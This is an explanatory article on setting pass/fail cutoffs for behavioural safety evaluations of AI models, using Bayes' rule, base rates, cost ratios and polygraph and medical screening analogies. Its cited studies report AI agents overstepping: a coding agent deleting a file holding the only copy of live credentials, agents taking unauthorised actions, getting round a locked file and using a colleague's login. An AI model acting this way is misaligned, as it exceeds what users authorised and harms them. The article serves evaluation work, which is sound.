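# Choosing pass/fail cutoffs for behavioural safety evaluations of AI models

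## What a pass/fail cutoff decides

A behavioural safety evaluation tests how an AI model acts when it has the chance to misbehave. Evaluators place the model in a series of situations, count how often it misbehaves, and use the count to decide whether to release the model or hold it back. The cutoff is the test result at which a model goes from passing to failing. Developers act on such tests. For example, Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

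A cutoff can pass an unsafe model or fail a safe one. Passing an unsafe model usually does far more harm, which favours a strict cutoff, but a stricter cutoff also fails more safe models. How strict it should be depends on how common unsafe models are and how well the test distinguishes them from safe ones.

### One test, from prompt to rate

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents (AI models that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer) do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

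Software recorded a transcript of each run by logging every command the agent ran and comparing the files before and after. A grader then labels the transcript as misbehaviour or not. The grader can be a person, another AI model or, as here, a set of fixed rules, one of which fires when .env.old disappears. The rules flagged 27.7% of this agent's runs across 500 such scenarios, and this percentage is its misbehaviour rate. The rate was 1.1% when the same model, Sonnet 4.6, ran inside OpenHands, an agent framework that stops to ask the user before continuing. Strictly speaking, a pass therefore applies to a model together with the software around it.

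Tests of dangerous capability address a different question, which an explainer by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sums up as "is the model capable?" For instance, can a chatbot supply the protocol for a particular virology experiment? One convincing success is strong evidence that it can. A behavioural evaluation instead assumes that the agent can delete a file, and measures how often it does so unasked.

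*ScopeBench* (2026), a set of security exercises for AI agents, measures both. Each agent attempts an exercise with no restrictions, which shows what it can do, and then in a separate trial under a stated limit that it must break to succeed. Agents broke the limit in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Those figures overstate how often the agents would break a limit if they could also succeed within it. An agent that fails the restricted trial may have tried to break the limit and been unable to, so failure does not show restraint.

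Completing a task also doesn't show that an agent did only what the user authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran AI agents through 286 everyday delegated tasks in 24 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents completed the task in 6,327 runs, and in 1,209 of those they did something the user had not authorised.

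### The grader's cutoff and the model's cutoff

A pass/fail behavioural safety evaluation needs two cutoffs. The grader's cutoff sets when a transcript counts as misbehaviour, and the model's cutoff sets how much misbehaviour fails the model. "Cutoff" on its own means the model's cutoff, but the grader's cutoff is applied first and can change the result without anyone noticing.

The effect of a cutoff is easiest to see when the grader gives a score. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models score each response from 0 to 5 and accepted it if the average was at least 4. Only 8.1% of responses were accepted in situations where the agent should check something before going ahead. Lowering the cutoff to 3 would also accept responses that averaged between 3 and 4, so the figure could rise even if the responses stayed the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts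 a response as misaligned when its behaviour score is below 30. Because the results can depend on that number, it also checks whether the ranking of models holds at cutoffs from 10 to 50. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, scores each behaviour from 0 to 10 and gives each its own cutoff, chosen so that as few flags as possible are wrong, which normally means missing more of the real cases.

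A yes/no label also depends on a threshold, even though nobody has written it down. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used an AI grader to look for agents that edited files when the user had only asked questions. A human checked ten of the transcripts and disagreed with the grader on three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, and the human had assumed that such edits did not matter. Weighted to the full set of 300 audits, the human's reading would have upheld about 55% of the grader's flags, though this is a rough figure because it rests on ten transcripts. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over an AI agent that was asked to send some performance dates to a booking agent and added the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human and AI graders agreed about what the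 agent had sent, but only the human called it overstepping.

Such differences between graders can decide whether a model is released. Qu and colleagues used rules to label 50 runs and had two people label the same runs. One person flagged 15, the other flagged 19, and the rules flagged 25. If all 50 runs had come from one candidate model and the cutoff had been 20 flagged runs, the model would have passed with either person as grader and failed under the rules. A limit such as "no more than two violations per thousand tasks" therefore means little until the developer has decided what counts as a violation.

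### Where "unsafe" begins

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests candidate models for acting beyond what the user authorised. It calls a model unsafe if the model does this in 1 of 1,000 deployed tasks, and safe if it does so in 1 of 10,000. Unsafe models make up 10% of the candidates tested. Releasing an unsafe model is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

A "safe" model here can still cause harm. At a million tasks a day, the safe model oversteps about 100 times and the unsafe one about 1,000 times. The developer has decided that 100 times a day is acceptable.

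Real models misbehave at a whole range of rates, so even before any test is run, calling one unsafe requires choosing a rate that counts as unsafe. Among the 24 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested, the share of runs with unauthorised actions ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. All of them would be unsafe if the limit were 10%, and none would be if it were 30%. The invented case leaves a gap between its two rates, and a model that oversteps in 1 of 3,000 tasks falls into it. That gap is tolerable as long as the developer firmly wants to stop models at the upper rate and release those at the lower one, and does not much mind whether models in between are stopped or released.

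The rate also depends on which tasks go into it. Lim and Neo ran three current models through 100 sessions for each of three situations. When a colleague's login was in a nearby file, the models used it in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. When a file the model needed was locked, they got round the lock in 87 to 94. A different model did worst in each situation. The invented case avoids this problem by defining its rates over deployed tasks. For simplicity, it also assumes that the test tasks match the deployed ones exactly and that the grader makes no mistakes.

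### Four outcomes

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 test tasks per candidate and fails any model that oversteps even once. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Unsafe model (100) | Safe model (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails the test** | Correct fail: 63 | False fail: 86 |
| **Passes the test** | False pass: 37 | Correct pass: 814 |

A false pass is an unsafe model that passes the test. Statisticians would call this a false negative, because "positive" here means flagged as unsafe. A false fail, or false positive, is a safe model that fails. Sensitivity is the probability that an unsafe model fails, which is 63% in this case. The false-fail rate is the probability that a safe model fails, which is 86 out of 900, or about 9.5%.

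Each probability is calculated within a single column of the table, so neither would change if unsafe candidates were twice as common. The chance that a failed model is unsafe would change, because it is calculated across a row.

The cost ratio is the harm done by a false pass divided by the harm done by a false fail. At a ratio of 50, the 37 false passes in the table do as much harm as 1,850 false fails would, and 86 false fails occurred. No test produces this ratio. It is a judgement about how much unauthorised actions harm users compared with how much a delay harms the developer and the people who would have used a good model.

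All four outcomes apply to whole models, but a grader's mistake about a single transcript can cause a false fail. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. An AI grader flagged some of the runs. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and found that every flag in the sample was wrong. If one flag were enough to fail a model, those errors alone could have caused a model with no confirmed sabotage to fail.

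### Base rate and misbehaviour rate

The base rate is the share of candidate models that are unsafe, before anyone has seen a test result. In the invented case it is 10%. The misbehaviour rate is the share of tasks on which a given model misbehaves, which is 0.1% for an unsafe candidate. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages used to describe unsafe models.

Suppose 10% of candidate models are unsafe, and an unsafe model oversteps in 1 of 1,000 tasks. Someone planning the test might misread "10% are unsafe" as meaning that an unsafe model oversteps in 10% of tasks. They would then think 50 tasks were plenty, because a model with that rate would overstep at least once more than 99% of the time. At the real rate, an unsafe model gets through 50 tasks without overstepping about 95% of the time. The test would pass nearly every model, and the clean results would look reassuring.

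The opposite swap causes harm when the developer interprets the test results. A developer that mistakes 0.1% for the base rate expects one unsafe model among 1,000 candidates when there are 100. If it then used Bayes' rule to combine that base rate with the test result, it would dismiss almost every fail as a false alarm.

Published evaluations nearly always report misbehaviour rates. Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs. This is the share of runs, not the share of models that are unsafe, and all 24 combinations overstepped in some runs. Estimating the base rate of unsafe models requires a record of past candidates and how they turned out.

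### Moving the cutoff

With 1,000 test tasks, an unsafe model misbehaves once on average and a safe one 0.1 times. The counts vary by chance, so about 37% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones show no misbehaviour at all. A zero could come from either kind of model, so no cutoff separates the two groups cleanly.

The developer can move the cutoff. The table gives the results for the 1,000-task test and for a 3,000-task test.

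| Model fails at | 1,000 tasks: sensitivity | 1,000 tasks: false-fail rate | 3,000 tasks: sensitivity | 3,000 tasks: false-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more (every model fails) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 or more | 63% | 9.5% | 95% | 26% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 0.5% | 80% | 3.7% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.02% | 58% | 0.4% |

A test's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows its false-fail rate on the horizontal axis and its sensitivity on the vertical axis at each cutoff. A test that failed models at random would produce a straight diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect test's curve would reach the top left corner, where every unsafe model fails and no safe one does.

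Changing the cutoff on a given test reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. On the shorter test, raising the cutoff for failing from one violation to two cuts the false-fail rate from 9.5% to 0.5%, but sensitivity, the share of unsafe models that fail, drops from 63% to 26%. This happens because safe and unsafe models both produce the results that a looser cutoff changes from fail to pass.

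A better test has a different curve, closer to the top left corner. The 3,000-task test with a cutoff of two violations catches 80% of unsafe models and fails 3.7% of safe ones, while the 1,000-task test with a cutoff of one catches 63% and fails 9.5%. Per 1,000 candidates, the longer test reduces false passes from 37 to 20 and false fails from 86 to 33. The developer has to raise the cutoff to get both gains. If it triples the tasks but still fails any model with a single violation, it catches 95% of unsafe models but also fails 26% of safe ones, because a longer test gives a safe model more chances to commit a violation. A cutoff stated as a number of violations is therefore only meaningful for a test of a given length.

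The curve shows which pairs of error rates the developer can have, but not which pair to choose, because it doesn't include the cost ratio or the base rate.

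## What a pass or a fail means when unsafe models are rare

When a model fails the test, the developer needs to know the probability that it is unsafe, which is called the predictive value of a fail. In the 1,000-task test, 63 of the 149 models that failed were unsafe, so this value was 42%. The predictive value of a pass is the probability that a model that passed is safe. Both values depend on the base rate of unsafe models.

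### From error rates to predictive values

Bayes' rule converts the test's error rates into predictive values:

Predictive value of a fail = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false-fail rate)]

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are unsafe and fail. The denominator adds the safe candidates that fail, giving the share of all candidates that fail.

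Suppose the developer's test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-fail rate of 10%, round numbers that lie between the results of the 3,000-task test at cutoffs of one and two violations. With a 10% base rate, 9% of all candidates are unsafe and fail (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are safe and fail (0.9 × 0.1), so half of the failed models are unsafe. Another 1% of all candidates are unsafe and pass, and 81% are safe and pass, so 1 passed model in 82, or 1.2%, is unsafe.

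The same test gives very different predictive values at other base rates.

| Base rate | Failed models that are unsafe | Passed models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

*Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of teaching slides on psychological testing, uses odds to do the calculation more quickly. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability for an unsafe model divided by its probability for a safe one. For a fail here, it is 90% ÷ 10%, or 9. If 10% of models are unsafe, the odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 9, and a fail multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. If 1% are unsafe, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a fail raises them only to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

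In the table, a model that fails is 90% likely to be unsafe only when half of all candidates are unsafe. Treating the test's 90% detection rate as the chance that a failing model is unsafe ignores this base rate, and experienced professionals make similar mistakes. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when they judged written cases. In one case, a patient had a 5% chance of a fractured scaphoid, a bone in the wrist, before a scan. The scan detects 85% of fractures and gives a false alarm in 25% of patients without one, so a positive result raises the chance of a fracture to only about 15%.

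### When passing every model makes fewer mistakes

If 90% of candidate models are safe, a developer who skips the test and passes every model will be right 90% of the time. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made comparison with this kind of baseline the standard for psychological tests. They called a test efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone.

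The condition follows in two steps. With the test, the share of correct decisions is the unsafe models that fail plus the safe models that pass:

(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-fail rate)

Passing every model gets only the safe ones right, a share of 1 − base rate. Subtracting that from the first expression shows that the test makes more correct decisions only if:

base rate × sensitivity > (1 − base rate) × false-fail rate

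The left side represents the unsafe models that the test stops, and the right side represents the safe models that it stops by mistake. *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians* (Westbury, 2010) gives the algebraic proofs that Meehl and Rosen only allude to.

In the running case both sides equal 9%, so using the test and passing every model each give the right decision for 90% of candidates. At a 1% base rate the test is still right 90% of the time, but passing every model is right 99% of the time. To do better than passing every model with the same sensitivity, the test would need a false-fail rate below about 0.9%.

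Meehl and Rosen's condition is equivalent to requiring that a failed model be more likely unsafe than safe, because both compare the share of models that are unsafe and fail with the share that are safe and fail. The same comparison explains a shortcut from Matthews (2025), which is that a fail is probably wrong if the test's false-alarm rate and miss rate are both higher than the base rate of unsafe models. A developer needs only a rough idea of the base rate to use this shortcut.

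Vrieze's slides include a real example from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. At the lower of two cutoffs, one of its scales detected every case. Where 45% of people were cases, this cutoff classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that nobody was a case. Where 16% were cases, it classified 74% correctly, compared with 84% for assuming that nobody was a case. The higher cutoff only matched that 84%.

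Meehl and Rosen complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test was more accurate than assuming the same result for everyone. Readers of AI evaluations have the same problem when a report gives only misbehaviour rates.

### Counting costs instead of errors

Meehl and Rosen's condition gives every wrong decision equal weight, so it is the wrong measure for a release decision in which a false pass does 50 times as much harm as a false fail. The developer should instead compare expected harm, which weights each error by how much harm it does.

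If a false fail carries a loss of 1 and a false pass a loss of 50, then at a 10% base rate, passing every model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 per candidate. Failing every model has an expected loss of 0.9. With the test, 1% of candidates are false passes, which contribute 0.5, and 9% are false fails, which contribute 0.09, for a total of 0.59. The test makes as many errors as passing every model does, but its expected loss is 88% lower because most of its errors are false fails.

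Failing every model is the more competitive alternative, with an expected loss of 0.9. Few developers would adopt this policy, but comparing against it shows whether a pass is reassuring enough to act on. The table gives the expected loss per candidate at four base rates, with the lowest-loss option in bold.

| Base rate | Pass every model | Fail every model | Use the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.05** | 1.00 | 0.10 |
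| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | **0.15** |
| 10% | 5.00 | 0.90 | **0.59** |
| 20% | 10.00 | **0.80** | 1.08 |

At a base rate of 1%, using the test is still the best option, even though about 92% of fails are false alarms. Releasing a failed model would carry an 8.3% chance of a loss of 50, an expected loss of about 4, whereas holding it back has an expected loss of less than 1. At 0.1%, unsafe models are so rare that false fails cause more loss than the test prevents. At 20%, about 2.7% of passed models are unsafe, which is too many to release at this ratio of losses, so the developer would need a better test.

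This reply to Meehl and Rosen depends on a cost ratio that nobody can measure. Vrieze shows how much such numbers matter with an invented example in which 1% of patients would die by suicide if not admitted to hospital. The best policy is to admit none of the patients under one set of costs and all of them under another. He asks whose costs should count and how anyone would measure them.

The developer can decide whether to use the test without knowing exactly how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. At a 10% base rate, the test beats both blanket policies if a false pass is between 1 and 81 times as bad as a false fail. At a 1% base rate, the range is 11 to about 890. People who disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 70 can therefore still agree to use this test, although they may want different cutoffs, because the best cutoff also depends on the ratio.

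### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening for something much rarer than 1 in 10 is harder. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on lie-detector tests at the request of the US Department of Energy, which had ordered them for scientists in sensitive posts. It calculated the results of testing a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. It did this for a strict setting, which catches most spies, and a lenient one, which wrongly flags few loyal employees.

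| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the strict setting, 1,606 people fail and 99.5% of them are loyal, which is about 200 loyal employees for each spy who fails. At the lenient setting, 8 of the 10 spies pass, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. Passing all 10,000 employees without a test would be 99.9% correct. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging whether a test finds rare cases.

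The low base rate is the main reason so few of the employees who fail are guilty. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who worked on the review, applies the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the strict setting, about 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty, compared with 0.5% of the employees who fail.

A pass is also weak evidence. An employee with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test still has about a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing at the lenient setting. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among security officials that a person who passes is "cleared". Its example was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years. Even if he had taken three such tests in that time without trying to beat them, he would probably have done considerable damage before being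 detected. Officials may relax other precautions after a pass, and a developer could make the same mistake by cutting back on post-release monitoring because a model had passed a lenient test.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening gave the US Department of Energy "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

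The table alone does not prove this. Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees. Anyone who thinks missing a spy is more than about 260 times as bad as failing a loyal employee should prefer the strict setting, and someone worried about nuclear secrets might well think so. The National Research Council declined to set such a ratio because it saw no scientific basis for putting these harms on a single scale. It also based its conclusion on the facts that real polygraphs are less accurate than the one in the table and that a strict setting can damage security by driving out skilled staff.

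The review expected more investment in polygraphs to bring only modest gains in accuracy, but AI developers can often improve a behavioural test by adding tasks. In the running case, increasing the number of tasks from 1,000 to 3,000 improved the test.

### Testing in two stages

Doctors also screen for uncommon conditions with imperfect tests, but a positive result usually leads to a better test before any treatment. A mammogram, for example, may lead to a biopsy. The first test is cheap and sensitive, so it misses few cases but raises many false alarms. The second is more accurate and more expensive, and only people who test positive on the first need it. The polygraph had no such follow-up. The National Research Council advised that, if agencies used it at all, they should investigate further before acting against an employee who failed.

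Suppose the developer in the running case screens 1,000 candidates with the 3,000-task test. Any model with at least one violation takes a second test of 10,000 new tasks, and fails that test if it commits four or more violations. The second test is expensive because experts check the flagged transcripts by hand. If every candidate took the second test, 99% of unsafe models and 1.9% of safe ones would fail. The expected costs below exclude the cost of running the tests.

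| Procedure | Unsafe models that fail (of 100) | Safe models that fail (of 900) | Failed models that are unsafe | Expected cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 95 | 233 | 29% | 0.48 |
| Screen, then second test | 94 | 4 | 96% | 0.30 |
| Second test for every model | 99 | 17 | 85% | 0.07 |

The second test clears nearly all the safe models that the screen stopped and wrongly passes only one more unsafe model. With the screen, the developer runs this long, expensive test on 328 models instead of 1,000, but accepts six false passes instead of one, because the second test never examines the unsafe models that got through the screen. The screen therefore has to be sensitive, and a developer that can afford to run the long test on every candidate should skip the screen.

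The second test has to be sensitive too. Suppose the developer has two tests, each with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-fail rate, and fails a model only if it fails both. If the tests err independently, 81% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones fail. About 90% of failed models are then unsafe, so a fail is much more believable than with one test. But the expected loss rises from 0.59 with one test to 0.96, which is worse than failing every candidate. A developer that gives failed models a second attempt at a similar test applies this same rule.

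If failing either test is instead enough to fail a model, 99% of unsafe models and 19% of safe ones fail, and the expected loss drops to 0.22. The National Research Council calls this parallel testing, and calls the two-stage method serial testing. When false passes are the worse error, parallel testing is the better way to combine two equally good tests, even though only 37% of the models it fails are unsafe.

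These figures assume that the two tests err independently, meaning that a safe model that failed the first is no more likely than any other safe model to fail the second. Vrieze warns that independent, valid evidence is rare and that combining correlated tests is tricky. In AI evaluations, a shared grader can make both tests err on the same models. Suppose half of the 233 safe models that failed the screen did so because an AI grader counted harmless edits to documentation as violations. If the second test uses the same grader, those models fail again. The two-stage procedure then produces about 119 false fails instead of 4, and only 44% of failed models are unsafe. If the grader's mistake accounted for all 233, the second stage would clear none of them.

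Two tests can also miss the same unsafe models. Lim and Neo's agents behaved very differently depending on whether they met a locked file or a colleague's login, so this could happen if both tests leave out locked files. In the parallel example, sensitivity would then stay at 90%, but the false-fail rate would still rise to 19%. The expected loss would be 0.67, compared with 0.59 for a single test. A second test is therefore most useful when it uses different situations and a different grader. In the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, for instance, running the same AI grader again might have repeated its false flags.

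## Deriving the cutoff from error costs and the base rate

The best cutoff is the one with the lowest expected loss. To find it, the developer compares the expected loss from releasing a model with the expected loss from holding it back, for each possible test result. A result should count as a pass if releasing the model has the lower expected loss.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, given its test result, and let R be the cost ratio. As before, a false fail carries a loss of 1 and a false pass a loss of R. Releasing the model causes a loss only if it is unsafe, so the expected loss is p × R. Holding it back causes a loss only if it is safe, so the expected loss is 1 − p. Release is better when p × R is less than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

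p < 1 ÷ (1 + R)

If passing an unsafe model is 50 times as bad as failing a safe one, a model should pass only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/51, or about 2%. If the two errors were equally bad, the limit would be 1/2, as is implicit in Meehl and Rosen's comparison.

This limit is why the earlier test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-fail rate was worth using at a base rate of 10% but not at 20%. The share of passed models that were unsafe was 1.2% at the lower base rate and 2.7% at the higher one.

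The formula applies to any choice between two categories. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) attributes it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives it for deciding whether to release an AI model.

Kaur states the rule as a limit on the likelihood ratio, which is easier to apply to a test result. A probability below 1/(1 + R) is the same as odds below 1 to R. The odds after the test are the prior odds (the odds before it) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a model should pass only if:

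likelihood ratio < 1 ÷ (R × prior odds)

With a 10% base rate, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the limit is 9/50, or 0.18. A passing result must therefore be less than about a fifth as probable from an unsafe model as from a safe one. In Kaur's own example, a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, which gives a limit of 0.01.

The table gives the likelihood ratios for the two tests in the running case.

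| Violations | Likelihood ratio, 1,000 tasks | Likelihood ratio, 3,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 41 | 6.7 |

On the 3,000-task test, only a result with no violations is below 0.18, so the developer should fail any model with at least one violation. On the 1,000-task test, even a result with no violations is above 0.18, so no result is good enough to pass a model, and the developer would do better to hold back every candidate than to rely on that test. A test needs about 1,900 tasks before a result with no violations falls below 0.18.

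The rule needs calibrated probabilities rather than scores that only rank cases. *To do or not to do* (2021) sets out this condition for cost-based decisions in general. If an AI grader gives a model a "risk score" of 0.01, the developer can compare it with 1/51 only if about 1% of the models with that score are unsafe.

### Setting a cutoff on a score

Many tests produce a score instead of a count. For example, a grader might rate how far each response oversteps, and the developer might average the ratings. Signal detection theory shows where to put the cutoff on such a score.

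Suppose that safe models' scores and unsafe models' scores each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. Safe models average 0 and unsafe models average 2. A randomly chosen unsafe model would then score higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time, so this is a fairly good test.

For these curves, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(2x − 2). It equals 1 at a score of 1, halfway between the averages, and rises with the score. Setting it equal to the limit from the decision rule and taking logarithms gives:

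cutoff = 1 + ½ × ln[1 ÷ (R × prior odds)]

In the running case, the limit is 0.18, its logarithm is −1.71, and the cutoff is 0.14. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives a more general version that allows curves any distance apart and a separate cost for each of the four outcomes.

| Cost ratio | Base rate | Cutoff | Safe models that fail | Unsafe models that pass |
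|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.14 | 44% | 3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.10 | 2% | 54% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.34 | 9% | 26% |

If a false pass and a false fail are treated as equally bad, the best cutoff is the one that produces the fewest errors. It is higher than the average unsafe model's score, and more than half of unsafe models pass. But if a false pass is 50 times as bad as a false fail, this cutoff has an expected loss of 2.71 per candidate, compared with 0.56 for a cutoff of 0.14 and 0.90 for failing every model.

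Lowering the base rate from 10% to 1% moves the cutoff from 0.14 to 1.34. At the 1.34 cutoff, 26% of unsafe models pass, but only 10 of every 1,000 candidates are unsafe, so two or three unsafe models pass per 1,000 candidates. At the 10% base rate and the stricter cutoff of 0.14, about three do.

Kaivanto and Steel use tuberculosis testing to show how strongly the base rate can affect the best cutoff. They assume a cost ratio of 400 and a test whose two curves are only one standard deviation apart. Where 0.05% of people have the disease, as they assume for the United States, the best cutoff wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people and detects 14% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the figure was 0.87%, the best cutoff for the same test wrongly flags 78% of healthy people and detects 96% of cases. A high cost ratio therefore doesn't always call for a strict cutoff.

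Real models may not form two groups. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) varied a detection threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 for 11 AI models. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but detection rates fell smoothly as the threshold rose, and no gap separated safe models from unsafe ones. Eleven models are too few to establish whether this holds generally, but a developer should not expect to find the cutoff from the scores alone. The two curves describe models at the two misbehaviour rates that the developer has chosen to call safe and unsafe.

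### When the base rate is unknown

A developer with no usable base rate can cap the share of unsafe models that pass, then choose the cutoff that fails the fewest safe models within that cap. This adapts the method of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who fixed the rate of one error and minimised the other. With the two curves above, a 1% cap gives a cutoff of −0.33, at which 63% of safe models fail.

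The developer has to choose the right error to cap. Scientists usually cap false alarms, often at 5%. If the developer did the same, it would allow 5% of safe models to fail, and 36% of unsafe models would pass. In the running case, this result is worse than failing every candidate.

A cap is easy to state and audit, and it can be set without knowing the base rate or choosing a cost ratio. But once the base rate is known, any cap implies a cost ratio. A 1% cap is the best choice at a 10% base rate only if a false pass is about 128 times as bad as a false fail, and at a 1% base rate only if it is about 1,400 times as bad. A developer that picks 1% because it is a round number may be far stricter than it intends.

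*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) applies a cap to the individual outputs of an AI system that generates answers and checks them. A simple comparison rule with a cap of 20% released 99% of the tasks classed as feasible and wrongly released 2 of the 30 classed as infeasible. The paper's own method, with a stricter cap of 10%, wrongly released none of the infeasible tasks but released only 77% of the feasible ones. With only 30 infeasible tasks, a method with a true false-release rate of 5% would make no errors about a fifth of the time.

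The minimax rule instead minimises the worst expected loss that any base rate could produce. The expected loss would be the false-fail rate if every candidate were safe, and 50 times the share of unsafe models that pass if every candidate were unsafe. At any base rate in between, it is a weighted average of these two values, so the worst case is smallest when they are equal. This happens at a cutoff near −0.26, where about 60% of safe models fail and 1.2% of unsafe models pass. The expected loss is then 0.60 at every base rate.

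That guarantee makes minimax attractive, but its expected loss is much higher than necessary when unsafe models are rare. The minimax cutoff is the one a developer would choose if it believed that about 20% of candidates were unsafe, the base rate at which even the best cutoff on this test has its highest expected loss. If the true base rate is 10%, the minimax cutoff has an expected loss of 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the best cutoff at that rate. If the true base rate is 1%, the losses are 0.60 and 0.22.

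A developer that doesn't know the exact base rate but is sure it is no higher than 10% can apply minimax to that range alone. The worst case within it is 10%, so the cutoff returns to 0.14. It is therefore worth looking for a rough upper limit on the base rate before adopting either rule.

### Estimating the base rate

A developer can start by estimating the base rate from its own record. If 2 of its last 20 models turned out to be unsafe, the estimate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With a cost ratio of 50 and the 3,000-task test, the best policy is to fail models with two or more violations if the base rate is at the bottom of that range, and to fail every model if it is at the top.

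The record is also biased if it covers only released models, because these have already passed a test. If 10% of candidates are unsafe and the test has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-fail rate, only 1.2% of the models that pass are unsafe. A developer that counted problems after release would get 1.2% and set its next cutoff too leniently. It needs to include the models that failed, ideally by testing some of them further to find out whether they were unsafe.

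Incident reports can reveal unsafe models that the developer missed, but many incidents go unreported, so a count of incidents gives a lower bound on the number of unsafe models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat reported cybercrime losses as a lower bound for the same reason. People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, whereas one estimate of worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Part of that difference is geographical.

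Expert judgement has to supplement the record of past models, particularly for a new developer or a new type of model. One way to combine the two is to treat the expert's estimate as if it came from some number of past models. Suppose an expert estimates a base rate of 10%, and the developer gives this estimate the weight of ten models, one of them unsafe. If none of the developer's 20 actual models was unsafe, the combined estimate is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. The record alone would give a base rate of 0%, at which the decision rule would pass any model, whatever its test result. The weight of ten is a judgement, so the developer should try other weights.

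The developer also has to decide which past models resemble the candidate. Kaivanto and Steel point out that tuberculosis is up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. They argue that testing prisoners with the general population's cutoff amounts to valuing prisoners' lives less. Similarly, if agents that can edit files have been unsafe more often than chatbots, a single cutoff based on the average of the two rates gives the agents' users less protection than the stated cost ratio requires.

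Kaur notes that the rate at which models produce some catastrophic harms is contested and largely unmeasured. The share of unsafe models is even harder to estimate for those harms because it depends on that rate.

### Estimating the costs

The cost of an error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been after the correct decision. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with published estimates for lead-poisoning tests. A missed case cost $6,159, but a detected case still cost $4,361, so missing it added $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct negative result $63, a difference of $105. Missing a case was therefore about 17 times as costly as a false alarm. Dividing the full cost of a missed case by the full cost of a false alarm would have given a ratio of about 37.

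Benefits enter the calculation in the same way. Philosophers have disagreed about whether scientists setting a standard of evidence should consider only the harm their mistakes could do or also the benefits of being right. Kaivanto and Steel reply that a lost benefit is a cost, so a calculation of expected cost has to include both. In a release decision, the cost of failing a safe model includes the good it would have done.

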